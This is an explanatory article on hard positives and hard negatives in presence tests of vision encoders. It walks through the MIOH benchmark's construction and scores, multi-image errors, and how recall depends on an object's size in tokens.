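# Hard Positives and Hard Negatives in Tests of Vision Encoders: Small, Occluded and Contextually Misleading Objects

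## What hard positives and hard negatives are

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can use to identify what the image contains. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3 are well-known examples. Benchmark builders use presence questions, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image, to test how reliably an encoder registers objects. They choose some of these questions because they are difficult. A hard positive is an image and object pair in which the object is present but hard to detect, usually because it is small or partly covered. An example is a computer mouse half under a sheet of paper. A hard negative is a pair in which the object is absent although the scene suggests it, such as "mouse" paired with an image of a desk that has a keyboard and a monitor but no mouse.

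### From pixels to an answer

Most current encoders follow the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of side P, which gives N = HW/P² patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, and adds a learned vector that records the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called self-attention mixes information from all the vectors into each one. The output is one vector per patch, called a patch token. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) began training with 256-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, so the encoder produced a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patch tokens. At that patch size, a mouse 32 pixels long and 16 wide has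 the area of two patches.

Self-attention lets a patch token contain information from other patches. For example, the token for the empty spot where a mouse would lie can contain some information about the keyboard next to it.

Many uses need a single vector for the whole image, called the pooled embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a learned vector, the class token, to the sequence and used its final state as the summary. CLIP does the same. SigLIP 2 has no class token. *Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner* (2026) describes it as using one learned vector that attends over the patch tokens and combines them into the summary. With either method, a mouse that covers two patch tokens is combined with 254 tokens of desk.

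Pooling probably loses some detail, though the evidence is indirect. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three language models and looked for a measurement that would take little compute and predict how well the finished systems performed. The original measurement checks whether images with similar vectors also have captions that the language model represents similarly. With one vector per image, it had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the systems' benchmark scores. Comparing images patch by patch raised the correlation to 0.55. But statistically rescaling the vectors, without comparing patches, raised it to 0.78, so pooling was not the original measurement's only problem.

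The patch tokens can also get worse while the pooled embedding improves. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) observed this during long training runs in *DINOv3*. Image classification from the class token kept improving, but segmentation, which labels every region of the picture and depends on the patch tokens, got worse after about 200,000 steps. They then added a training objective that repaired it. A good score from the pooled embedding is therefore weak evidence about the information in the patch tokens.

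An encoder does not output a yes or no by itself, and the simplest way to get one is to compare the image with text. CLIP has a second network that turns text into vectors, so a tester can encode "a photo of a computer mouse", take the cosine similarity between that vector and the image's pooled embedding (1 when the two point the same way), and count anything above a threshold as a yes. The threshold is the tester's addition. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, used the similarities to pick the most likely of several class names. SigLIP 2's training is closer to a yes-or-no question because it classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or not. Even so, the classification is about whether a whole caption fits the image, and few captions list every object in the image.

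A tester can instead train a small classifier on the encoder's vectors, using labelled pictures with and without a mouse. The simplest such classifier, a single linear layer, is called a linear probe.

The tester can instead ask a vision-language model the question in words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connection is one trainable matrix that converts CLIP's features into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. Other connectors also reduce the number of features. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 averages the 4,096 patches of an 896-pixel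 image down to 256 tokens, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. A wrong "no" about the mouse may come from the encoder, from this reduction, or from the language model.

### The four cases

Presence and difficulty together give four kinds of question.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Mouse present** | Large and in plain view on a bare desk | Half under a sheet of paper |
| **Mouse absent** | A photograph of a beach | A desk with a keyboard and a monitor |

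Difficulty depends on the photograph and the label together. The photograph of the desk without a mouse is a hard negative for "mouse", an easy positive for "keyboard" and an easy negative for "zebra".

Benchmarks define hard positives and hard negatives slightly differently. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a present object as hard if it is small, heavily occluded or has few contextual cues. An absent object is hard if it often appears alongside the things in the picture, or if the picture is semantically similar to it. In one of the benchmark's hard negatives, which is similar to the desk example, the absent object is a keyboard and the images show office-like rooms and game consoles.

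"Short of contextual cues" extends the hard positive beyond small and occluded objects to include, for example, a mouse on a bathroom shelf, even if it is large in the image and fully visible. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, built a test of about 40,000 yes-or-no items around this wider idea, using objects that have little to do with the main scene or that appear in an unusual form. They argue that training ties words mainly to the principal objects in a picture and neglects the rest. This is plausible, given how people write captions. However, their mathematical derivation assumes that principal objects leave more evidence in an image, so it makes the hypothesis precise without proving it.

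### Two error rates, and what a random sample hides

Two numbers describe how a model does on these questions:

Recall = (yes answers on images with the mouse) / (all images with the mouse)

False positive rate = (yes answers on images without the mouse) / (all images without the mouse)

If a model outputs yes for 70 of 100 photographs of a half-covered computer mouse, its recall on hard positives is 70%. If it also outputs yes for 20 of 100 photographs of desks that have a keyboard but no mouse, its false positive rate on hard negatives is 20%. Neither number is useful alone, because a model that always outputs yes has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

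Models differ in whether they do worse on hard positives or hard negatives. On the object-existence questions in the benchmark of Min and colleagues, GPT-5 was right on 88.6% of hard negatives and 78.4% of hard positives. InternVL3.5-8B Instruct, an open model also from 2025, was right on only 59.5% of hard negatives but 75.5% of hard positives. Across all 29 models tested, the averages were 62.4% on easy questions, 51.5% on hard positives and 51.9% on hard negatives. The questions were multiple choice and each covered several images, so guessing would not average 50%, and the figures are not directly recall or false positive rates.

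A random sample of photographs would mostly miss such failures, because the objects people photograph tend to be large in the frame and unobstructed. Absent objects are even easier. Suppose a photograph of a desk contains six objects from a list of eighty everyday ones. Nearly all of the other seventy-four, such as giraffes, surfboards and traffic lights, would be unexpected there. Only a few, such as the mouse, are objects the scene suggests. A tester who picks an absent object at random will therefore usually pick one that is easy to rule out.

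An invented count shows how much this can conceal. Of 1,000 presence questions about a mouse, let 100 be hard:

| Case | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Present, in plain view | 450 | 450 |
| Present, half under paper | 50 | 25 |
| Absent, no desk in the picture | 450 | 450 |
| Absent, keyboard on the desk | 50 | 25 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **950** |

The model scores 95% overall, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On the hard cases it scores 50%, which is what a coin would achieve. The general relation, with h for the share of hard questions, is

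overall accuracy = (1 − h) × accuracy on easy questions + h × accuracy on hard questions

and here it gives 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.95.

For the same reason, the overall score can hide improvements. A better model that gets 60 of the 100 hard questions right scores 96% overall. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 95% is about 0.7 points, so the one-point gain could easily be luck. If both models answer 1,000 hard questions instead, the gap becomes ten points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points on each score. Selecting hard images therefore makes the improvement easier to detect. However, a score on hard cases alone does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. That estimate also requires h, which depends on what users photograph and ask about.

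### Where the terms come from

Hard negatives were first used to fix a problem in training. Early object detectors slid a window across an image and classified every position, almost all of which were background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) puts the imbalance at up to 100,000 background examples for each object. Most of these examples are so easy to classify that they teach the detector little.

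They trace the standard remedy to Sung and Poggio, who trained face detectors in the mid-1990s and called the method bootstrapping. The detector first trains on all the examples of faces and a small random set of background patches. It then runs on more images, and the background patches it mistakes for faces are added to the training set before it trains again. Later work on detection renamed this hard negative mining, and *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* reported in 2018 that most successful detectors used some form of it. Shrivastava and colleagues extended the selection to objects as well as background. At each training step, their method ranks all candidate regions by how badly the detector does on them and trains on the worst. With one of their networks, this added 2.4 points of mean average precision, the usual detection score, over the ordinary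 rule for choosing regions.

Test builders kept the selection step of hard negative mining but dropped the retraining. A mined negative was a patch of background, whereas a test negative is a whole image paired with the name of something that isn't in it. A mined negative was also hard by definition, but only for one detector at one moment, because that detector had just got it wrong. A test meant for many models needs another way to decide which cases are hard, so builders use the object's size, how much of it is covered, and what it usually appears with.

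In 2023, several groups were testing vision-language models for object hallucination, which means reporting objects that are not in the image. One test from that year, POPE, recasts the problem as a binary classification task, according to *TruthPrInt* (2025). Another, NOPE, is a set of questions about absent objects. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that all ten models it covered hallucinated objects, and listed the object's relevance to the scene among the factors that affected the errors.

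### Altered captions are a different test

"Hard positive" and "hard negative" have another meaning in work on captions, where the text changes and the image stays the same. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) uses photographs with captions such as "fabric on black table". The hard negative replaces "black" with "white", which makes the caption false, while the hard positive replaces it with "ebony", which keeps the caption true. A model passes if it scores both true captions above the false one.

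On captions with a replaced word, the standard CLIP model ranked the original above the false caption 61.6% of the time, and ranked both true captions above it 46.8% of the time. Random guessing drops about as much, from 50% to 33.3%, so that drop alone shows little. A version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on hard negative captions dropped much more, from 87.6% to 48.9%, apparently because it had learned to treat a changed word as a sign of a wrong caption.

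The objects in those photographs don't have to be small, covered or missing. The table can fill the frame, and the errors may come entirely from the text encoder. A hard-positive score from a caption test therefore cannot be used to measure recall on half-hidden mice, although papers use the same name for both.

Altered images come closer to this kind of hard negative. In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues changed one thing in each photograph, such as replacing a dog on a couch with a doll, and had models match the two pictures with their two captions. The dog is missing from the edited picture, just as the mouse is missing from the desk. But the edit only has to be small and believable, so the couch need not make people expect a dog.

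## How one benchmark was built, from source images to scores

MIOH (Multi-Image Object Hallucination) is a benchmark for whole vision-language models that Min and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It is a useful example to follow from start to finish because it contains both hard positives and hard negatives.

MIOH has four tasks. Existence questions are about whether an object appears, or in which image, and counting questions are about how many there are. Attribute questions add a property, as in "red car", and position questions add a spatial relation, as in "a dog next to a cat". Min and colleagues divide each task into comprehensive questions about the whole set of images ("Is there at least one surfboard in any of these images?"), comparative questions about differences between images, and selective questions that require the model to pick the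 one image that fits. They wrote 26 templates, seven for each task except counting, which has five.

### Source images and their labels

For existence and counting, Min and colleagues needed photographs with a reliable list of the objects in them. The usual source is COCO, a set of about 123,000 everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories. Too many objects were missing or badly outlined in the original COCO labels, so they used a corrected version called COCO-ReM.

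Missing labels are especially harmful to hard negatives. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but the annotators overlooked the mouse. The photograph would look like an ideal hard negative for "mouse" based on its labels, and a model would lose a point for correctly answering yes.

*Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) describes how Singh, Yadav and colleagues made COCO-ReM. They looked through thousands of COCO's masks (the pixels labeled as belonging to each object) and found that some objects had no mask, some masks covered several objects, and partly hidden objects were outlined inconsistently. Some annotators had included whatever stood in front of the object, and others had left it out.

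To fix this, they first redrew the masks with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object when given a few points or a box. They then imported objects from LVIS, a separate and more thorough annotation of the same photographs. For the validation set, they also ran detectors trained on LVIS, inspected about 2,500 confident predictions by hand and kept 1,056. Finally, they removed duplicates, such as an armchair masked once as a chair and again as a couch. The validation set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689, and the training set from 860,001 to 1,093,027.

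Singh and colleagues checked only COCO-ReM's validation set by hand. Min and colleagues do not state which set their photographs came from, so it is unclear whether MIOH's labels were among those checked. They found that even COCO-ReM was less reliable in images with more than ten objects, so they limited counting questions to images with five or fewer.

For the other two tasks, attribute labels came from PACO, which records the parts and attributes of common objects in a standard form, and spatial relations came from Synthetic Visual Genome. The older Visual Genome lists only about 1.5 relations per subject, so a photograph can easily show a relation that its labels omit.

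### Selecting the hard images

Min and colleagues selected hard positives in two ways. The first was a set of rules applied to the labels, covering the size of the object's bounding box relative to the image, the area of its mask, and its position in the frame. Another rule set a minimum box size to keep the object visible, so the hard positives are small, but not as small as the smallest objects labeled in COCO.

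Mask area was meant to indicate occlusion, but a small mask can also belong to a small object in plain view. Elsewhere, the supplement describes the occlusion rule as measuring how much masks overlap, which is different from measuring their area. It does not explain how the two measurements are related.

The second way used the CLIP score, the image-text similarity from the previous section, with the text "A photo of [object]". For example, if an image's labels included a mouse but its score for "A photo of mouse" was unusually low, the image became a candidate. Min and colleagues expected this to find odd viewpoints, partly visible objects and unusual surroundings. It probably also finds many pictures where the mouse is clear but not the main subject, because the score uses only the pooled embedding.

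Hard negatives also came from two filters. For the first, the team counted how often objects appear together in COCO's training data:

P(mouse | keyboard) = (images with a mouse and a keyboard) / (images with a keyboard)

If 600 of 1,000 images with a keyboard also contained a mouse, the probability of a mouse given a keyboard would be 0.6, and the other 400 images would be candidate hard negatives. The second filter picked images with a high CLIP score for an object that the labels listed as absent. Both CLIP filters tend to select images that CLIP gets wrong, which is a problem when some of the tested models use CLIP as their encoder.

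It isn't clear whether an image had to pass both filters of a pair or only one. If one was enough, a mouse behind a sheet of paper and a fully visible mouse with a low CLIP score would both count towards the same hard-positive score, even though they may cause errors for different reasons.

### From images to questions

A program filled the templates with the selected images and produced multiple-choice questions, usually with four or five options. Many questions included "None of the above" as an option. Any number of the images in a question could be hard, from none to all of them, and Min and colleagues treat a question as harder when a higher proportion of its images are hard.

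The effect of a hard image also depends on how the question is worded. If four photographs each contain a mouse and one mouse is half covered by paper, missing that mouse leads to a wrong answer when the question is whether all four contain one, but not when it is whether at least one does, because any of the other three is enough. Min and colleagues do not report how many hard images a question needed before they counted it as hard.

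The program produced over 26,000 questions. Three annotators with experience in computer vision independently reviewed each one. They checked that the answer was correct, the question was clear, the options were valid and distinct, and everything agreed with the source labels. Disagreements were settled by majority vote, and questions that remained ambiguous were removed, leaving about 20,000.

The main problems were vague spatial relations in position questions and missed or miscounted objects in counting questions, so the corrected COCO labels still contained errors, at least for counting. No rate of agreement between the annotators has been published, and no breakdown of the removals by difficulty. A breakdown would have been useful because both the original annotators and the reviewers are most likely to miss small and hidden objects.

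The final step was to draw a sample of 3,484 questions, balanced across tasks, question patterns and sources of difficulty. These questions use 11,732 images. Most of the reduction from 26,000 therefore came from balancing the set rather than from finding errors.

### The missing thresholds

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a number for box size, mask area, position, co-occurrence probability or CLIP score. The supplement mentions only "empirical validation on representative samples" for the CLIP thresholds. The conference page for Min and colleagues' paper links to the paper and the supplement but not to code or data.

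Without the numbers, another team cannot tell how small the "small" objects were or apply the same selection to new photographs, for example to find out whether the results hold outside COCO. *More Images, More Problems?* (Das, Bulat and colleagues, 2026) does give a limit for MIMIC, a similar test built from COCO. MIMIC excludes images with objects whose boxes cover less than 5% of the image, to make sure that models can recognise every object. In an image 384 pixels square, a square object at that limit is 86 pixels wide, and one at 1% is 38 pixels wide. MIOH's average of 51.5% on hard-positive existence questions would be poor if its objects covered about 5% of the image and fairly good if they covered about 1%.

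Without the size of each object, a reader also cannot plot accuracy against size to see where accuracy starts to fall. The labels "easy" and "hard" provide only two points, an unknown distance apart.

### The scores

Min and colleagues tested 29 models. The best two, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results do not describe the models available at the end of 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column is for questions made harder by using more images. The results section gives this number as eight, but the design lists two, four, eight and ten.

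| Task and model | Easy | Hard positive | Hard negative | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, average | 62.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 30.0 |
| Existence, GPT-5 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 88.6 | 55.3 |
| Existence, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 56.4 |
| Counting, average | 24.3 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| Counting, GPT-5 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 35.7 |
| Counting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 59.4 | 66.4 | 40.0 |
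| Attribute, average | 37.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 26.9 |
| Position, average | 46.9 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 22.2 |

The average score across all tasks was 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.4%, GPT-5 63.1%, and the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, 49.1%. The two Mantis models, which differ in their vision encoder, scored almost the same, at 28.5% and 29.0%.

On existence questions, the average model lost about 11 points on each of hard positives and hard negatives. The two best models, GPT-5 and Gemini, lost less, except that GPT-5 lost 13 points on hard positives. Min and colleagues do not give the number of questions behind each score, but the open models' percentages are consistent with about 300 easy, 220 hard-positive and 200 hard-negative questions. With those numbers, the difference between two of GPT-5's scores has a standard error of about three points, so its loss on hard positives is real, but its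 2.8-point loss on hard negatives could be chance. Both of Gemini's losses could also be chance. The evidence that contextually misleading scenes lower scores comes mainly from the weaker models.

For counting, the paper's text describes a "marginal decline" on hard cases, but the average score was higher on hard positives (27.0%) and hard negatives (29.5%) than on easy questions (24.3%). Of the 29 models, 25 did better on hard negatives than on easy questions, and 17 did better on hard positives.

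Min and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear fall to a floor effect, meaning that the models were already close to chance (20% with five options, 25% with four) and had little room to get worse. This could plausibly explain flat scores but not rising ones. It also cannot apply to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored far above chance on the easy questions and still barely changed on hard negatives.

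A more likely explanation is that the easy and hard counting questions differ in other ways. The hard-negative questions may have smaller correct counts, or more of them may come from an easier template. One published example requires only counting the images that contain a train, which is simpler than counting every train. The set is also small, with roughly 180 easy and 116 hard-negative questions, judging by the percentages. All the models answered the same questions, so a slightly easier batch would raise most of their scores together, which makes the agreement of 25 models weaker evidence than it seems.

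The position scores suggest the same weakness. Thirteen models did better on hard positives than on easy questions, some by a wide margin. Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, scored 74.4% on hard positives and 46.2% on easy questions. The question format may be one reason. In the paper's examples, the easy position question has four images and five options, while the hard-positive and hard-negative ones have two images and four options. If the other questions are similar, the hard ones were easier in two ways unrelated to small or hidden objects. A matched control, an easier case that differs from the hard one only in the factor under test, would have removed this problem.

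The paper also reports a trade-off in which the open models that do best on easy questions drop the most on hard ones. The strongest of them, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had reported drops of 27.2% and 21.8%. This is partly because a model that guesses on the easy questions already scores near chance, so its score can't fall much on the hard ones and it looks robust.

### Seeing and combining

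Each MIOH question requires a model to detect objects in several images and then combine the results. The earlier *MIHBench* (2025) requires this in its simplest form. The correct answer to its existence question is yes only if the object is labeled as present in all three images.

A model that detects objects quite well in single images can still score low on questions about many images, because its detection errors add up even if it combines the results perfectly. If a model detects a half-covered mouse 90% of the time, and its errors on different images are independent, it will detect the mouse in all four of four images only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, and in all eight of eight images only 43% of the time.

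Min and colleagues ran a comparison to separate detection errors from errors in handling several images together. They asked models whether an object was in any of a set of images, using two forms of the question. In one, the model received all the images together. In the other, it answered a separate question about each image, and the researchers combined the answers. Detection errors build up in both forms, so a difference between them should come from handling the images together. Every model in the comparison did substantially better with the single-image form. The paper shows the scores only as bars in a chart.

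This is good evidence that the multi-image scores understate what the models can detect, but it is less certain that the whole difference comes from a failure to combine information across images. The single-image question needs only a yes or no, whereas MIOH's example of an "any image" question offers "all of them", "in some", "in none" and "I don't know". The paper does not state which options the comparison used. Some models may also receive each image in less detail when there are many, which would make small objects harder to detect. Finally, the single-image form can produce the right answer by accident. If a model misses the mouse in one photograph and wrongly reports one in another, the combined answer is still yes.

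Das and colleagues used counting to separate the two more thoroughly. In MIMIC they controlled how many images contained the objects and how many were distractors without them. When the objects were all in one image, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 66.5% as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 34. When the objects were in two images, adding distractors lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 12.5%. The 5% size limit excluded tiny objects, so failure to resolve the objects is an unlikely cause of the second fall.

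They also trained versions of LLaVA-OneVision on this kind of question, keeping the vision encoder frozen. On sets where four objects were spread over four images, accuracy rose from 9% to 45.8%. Since the encoder had not changed, its output must already have contained the information needed for the extra correct answers.

However, Das and colleagues concluded from another experiment that the length of the input did more harm than the number of images. When they averaged neighbouring image tokens, so that the language model received four to eight times fewer of them, counting improved in all the models they tried. Blurring the images without shortening the sequence did not help. If they are right, part of MIOH's fall to 30.0% on existence questions with more images may be a problem with long inputs in general. Most of their models were from 2024, but the newer Qwen3-VL-8B also did well when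 the objects were in one image and worse as they were spread over more.

Other tests have found a similar gap. *What's in Common?*, which introduced Common-O Bench in 2025, found that most models easily perceived objects in single images, but the best model scored only 35% on questions spanning multiple scenes and 1% on a version with more complex scenes. In October 2026, *OneScene-Bench* found that models still struggled to reconcile several views of one scene. Models also scored well above zero when given its questions without the images. MIOH has no test without images, so it is unknown how many of its correct answers depended on the photographs.

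## Selecting present objects that are small

To collect small hard positives, a test builder can select objects below a size limit from a set of labelled photographs. The limit can be in pixels, in share of the image's area, or in patch tokens. Only the measure in tokens accounts for the resizing that most encoders do before they process a photograph.

### Pixels, area and tokens

In COCO, an object is small if it covers fewer than 32² (1,024) pixels, medium if it covers up to 96² (9,216), and large if it covers more, according to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. By these limits, about 41% of COCO's labelled objects are small.

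Pixel limits work fairly well within COCO, where most photographs have similar dimensions, but they can fail on other images. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) applied them to birds in 4K video frames. None of the birds counted as small, although most were only 1/32 to 1/16 of the frame's size by side length. In a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, a bird at 1/32 is about 90 pixels across. If an encoder shrinks the frame to 224 pixels on its shorter side, that bird becomes about 9 pixels across, which is less than one patch.

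Measuring an object's size as a share of the image's area avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for how finely the encoder divides the image. A square object that covers a fraction f of an image with N patches spans √(fN) patches per side. A square object covering 1% of the image therefore spans 0.7 patches per side if the encoder uses 49 patches, 1.6 if it uses 256, and 3.2 if it uses 1,024.

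Tokens per side combines the object's size, the resizing and the size of a token:

S = ms/t

Here m is the object's side length in the original photograph, s is the resizing factor, and t is the side length of one token in the resized image. For an object that is not square, m is usually the square root of width times height. This overstates the size of thin objects. A pen 100 pixels long and 4 wide has an m of 20, but it may be less than a pixel wide after resizing, so the shorter side is also worth recording.

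The value of t depends on which part of the system is under test. For an encoder alone, t is the side length of a patch. Qwen3-VL has 16-pixel patches but merges each two-by-two block of patches before the language model receives it, so t is 32 pixels for the whole system. The same mouse has an S of 2 at the encoder and 1 at the language model.

### What resizing and cropping do to the object

Suppose a photograph is 640 by 480 pixels and contains a computer mouse 32 pixels square, right at COCO's limit for small objects. The usual preprocessing for CLIP models, which Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, describe, resizes the shorter side to the encoder's input size and then cuts out the central square. With a 224-pixel input and 14-pixel patches:

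s = 224/480 = 0.467

S = 32 × 0.467 / 14 = 1.07

With a 336-pixel input, s is 0.7 and S is 1.6. In every row of the following table, the mouse measures 32 pixels and covers 0.33% of the photograph, but S varies by a factor of more than four.

| Input side | Patch side | Mouse after resizing | Tokens per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 32 | 14.9 pixels | 0.47 |
| 224 | 16 | 14.9 pixels | 0.93 |
| 224 | 14 | 14.9 pixels | 1.07 |
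| 336 | 14 | 22.4 pixels | 1.60 |
| 512 | 16 | 34.1 pixels | 2.13 |

The crop can do more damage than the resizing. When resized to a height of 224 pixels, the photograph is 299 pixels wide, and the crop keeps only the central 224. This removes 80 pixels from each side of the original, a quarter of its width in total. If the mouse lies within one of those strips, the encoder receives a picture without a mouse, but the label is still "mouse present", so a correct "no" counts as a miss. If mice were spread evenly across the width of the photograph, the crop would remove 16% of them entirely and cut through another 11%.

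Padding the photograph to a square keeps everything in the picture, but the longer side must then fit into 224 pixels, so the resizing factor falls to 0.35 and S to 0.8. In *QLIP*, Chickering, Li and Chen (2025) show a photograph where neither cropping nor padding works. The question is about a person near the edge, but cropping removes that person and padding makes them too small to recognise.

A test builder can keep cropping from creating false labels by applying the same resizing and cropping to the object's box as to the photograph, and rejecting any pair whose box falls partly outside the crop. Chew and colleagues checked by eye that the objects were still visible in every preprocessed photograph in one of their datasets.

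### How recall depends on tokens per side

The most thorough measurements of recall against S come from Shi, Gan and Jiang's *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (October 2026). The researchers sent about 187,000 requests to 12 vision-language models, using 3,398 images with about 199,000 labelled objects. The images were architectural drawings, floor plans, natural photographs and 2,769 artificial images in which they controlled the size and number of objects.

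The task was harder than a presence question. The model received an image and a picture of the target, such as the symbol for a socket, and had to return the coordinates of every copy. A copy counted as found if a returned point lay within half the target's side length of the copy's centre. To calculate S for commercial models, whose internals are not public, Shi and colleagues sent blank images of various sizes and worked out the token grid from the number of tokens billed.

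In the main test of size, each artificial image had eight targets and eight similar-looking symbols on a white canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with thin grey lines in the background. The targets were between 8 and 64 pixels wide, with six images at each size. Recall rose gradually with S in all eight models tested this way, with no sharp threshold at one token.

| Model | S at which it finds half the targets | Mean recall when S is below 0.5 |
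|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.28 (extrapolated) | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.24 (extrapolated) | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.21 (extrapolated) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.05 (extrapolated) | 0.80 |

The extrapolated values show only that a model still found more than about half of the smallest targets. GPT-5.4's 0.05 would correspond to a symbol less than two pixels wide, which nobody could tell from its neighbours. Gemini 2.5's value is doubtful because the model may have detected many symbols that it could not locate. When Shi and colleagues asked it for the position of a single black dot, it was wrong by 24 to 203 pixels. It might do better on a presence question, which does not require a location.

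A model can recognise an object smaller than the patch that one token represents, because a token can hold a lot of detail. In the CLIP encoder that Chickering and colleagues describe, a patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 588 colour values and its token has 1,024 numbers. Whether the later layers preserve the detail depends on training.

Two comparisons in Shi and colleagues' study separate the effect of tokens from other factors. Gemini 3.8 lets the user choose how many tokens it uses for an image. With the same pixels and targets 8 pixels wide, its recall was 0.44 with about 257 tokens, 0.54 with 1,090 and 0.71 with 2,210. The targets' size in pixels and share of the area stayed the same, so neither measure could have predicted the improvement. Gemini 3.8 at its lowest setting has the same token grid as Gemini 2.5, but its recall on the same images was 0.58 higher. S describes what a model receives,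 but the S a model needs has to be measured for each model.

A larger S does not always help, either. Doubling the size of the images with 8-pixel targets raised GPT-5.6's recall from 0.65 to 0.83, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's stayed about the same. Enlarging an image gives the object more tokens but adds no detail. Shi and colleagues found four cases in which more pixels made results worse, all in OpenAI models with unusually large inputs. In one, GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored an F1 (a combination of recall and precision) of 0.89 on large drawings resized to 1,600 pixels, but only 0.33 at full resolution.

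### How much one request must report

The share of small objects that a model misses can depend on how many are in the image as well as on their size. Shi and colleagues also varied the number of targets while keeping their size, the canvas and the tokens constant. Qwen3-VL found all the targets when there were two per image, but 22% when there were 96. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 57% and Gemini 3.8 from 100% to 62%, while GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed. The models stopped listing early, placed points less accurately or included similar-looking symbols. They were not running out of space for their answers, because 335 of the 336 answers ended normally.

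Recall also depends on how much material the model has to search. When the researchers packed eight sections of a drawing into one image, keeping each symbol the same size in tokens, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47. The typical packed image had only four targets, so the need to list many answers cannot explain the fall.

This second effect is easy to mistake for an effect of size, because photographs with small objects often contain many of them. Shi and colleagues divided 150 natural photographs into three groups by the size of the objects. GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.51 on the small group (median S of 0.40), 0.83 on the medium group (1.07) and 0.91 on the large group (2.41). Enlarging the small group's photographs about fourfold raised their S to roughly 1.6, above that of the medium group, but F1 rose only to 0.59. Cutting the enlarged photographs into four raised F1 further, to 0.73,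 without changing S. So a good part of the original gap came from how much the model had to search and report at once.

A presence question needs only a one-word answer, so the model doesn't have to describe what is in the photograph, but it still has to search for the object. If the photographs with small computer mice also have the most cluttered desks, low recall cannot be attributed to size alone.

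### The newest models

Shi and colleagues measured the S at which both recall and precision reached 90% for five recent models and Qwen3-VL, using each vendor's default reasoning setting.

| Model | S for 90% recall and precision | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
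| Gemini 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.58 to 1.63 |
| Qwen3-VL | not reached at 2.8 | |

Gemini 4 needs less than half the S of Gemini 3.8 on the same token grid, and their intervals do not overlap. The difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 could be chance.

The newest models can also handle more targets at once. At an S of 1.5, GPT-6.1 found every target in images with 324 targets. Gemini 4 found 99% of 42, the most that fit into its image. Claude Opus 5.5 found at least 97% of up to 128 targets. With 196, it found every target in ten of the twelve images and returned an empty list for the other two.

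Real drawings were harder. When 34 architectural drawings were sent whole, recall was 0.97 for GPT-6.1, 0.85 for Gemini 4 and 0.83 for Claude Opus 5.5. Shi and colleagues then split the drawings into overlapping sections so that every symbol had an S of at least 1.5. This raised Gemini 4's recall to 0.98. Recall also rose to 1.00 for GPT-6.1 and 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5, but those gains could be due to chance. On large composite floor plans, the three models found only 50% to 63% of the symbols, and splitting made no clear difference for any model. Size in tokens is probably not the main problem there. About half of the symbols outside the first section of each plan differed in size from the reference picture by more than 20%, so the models may have treated them as different symbols.

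Raising S has a price, because the number of tokens grows with its square. Showing a whole image of W by H pixels at a given S takes at least

(WH/m²) × S²

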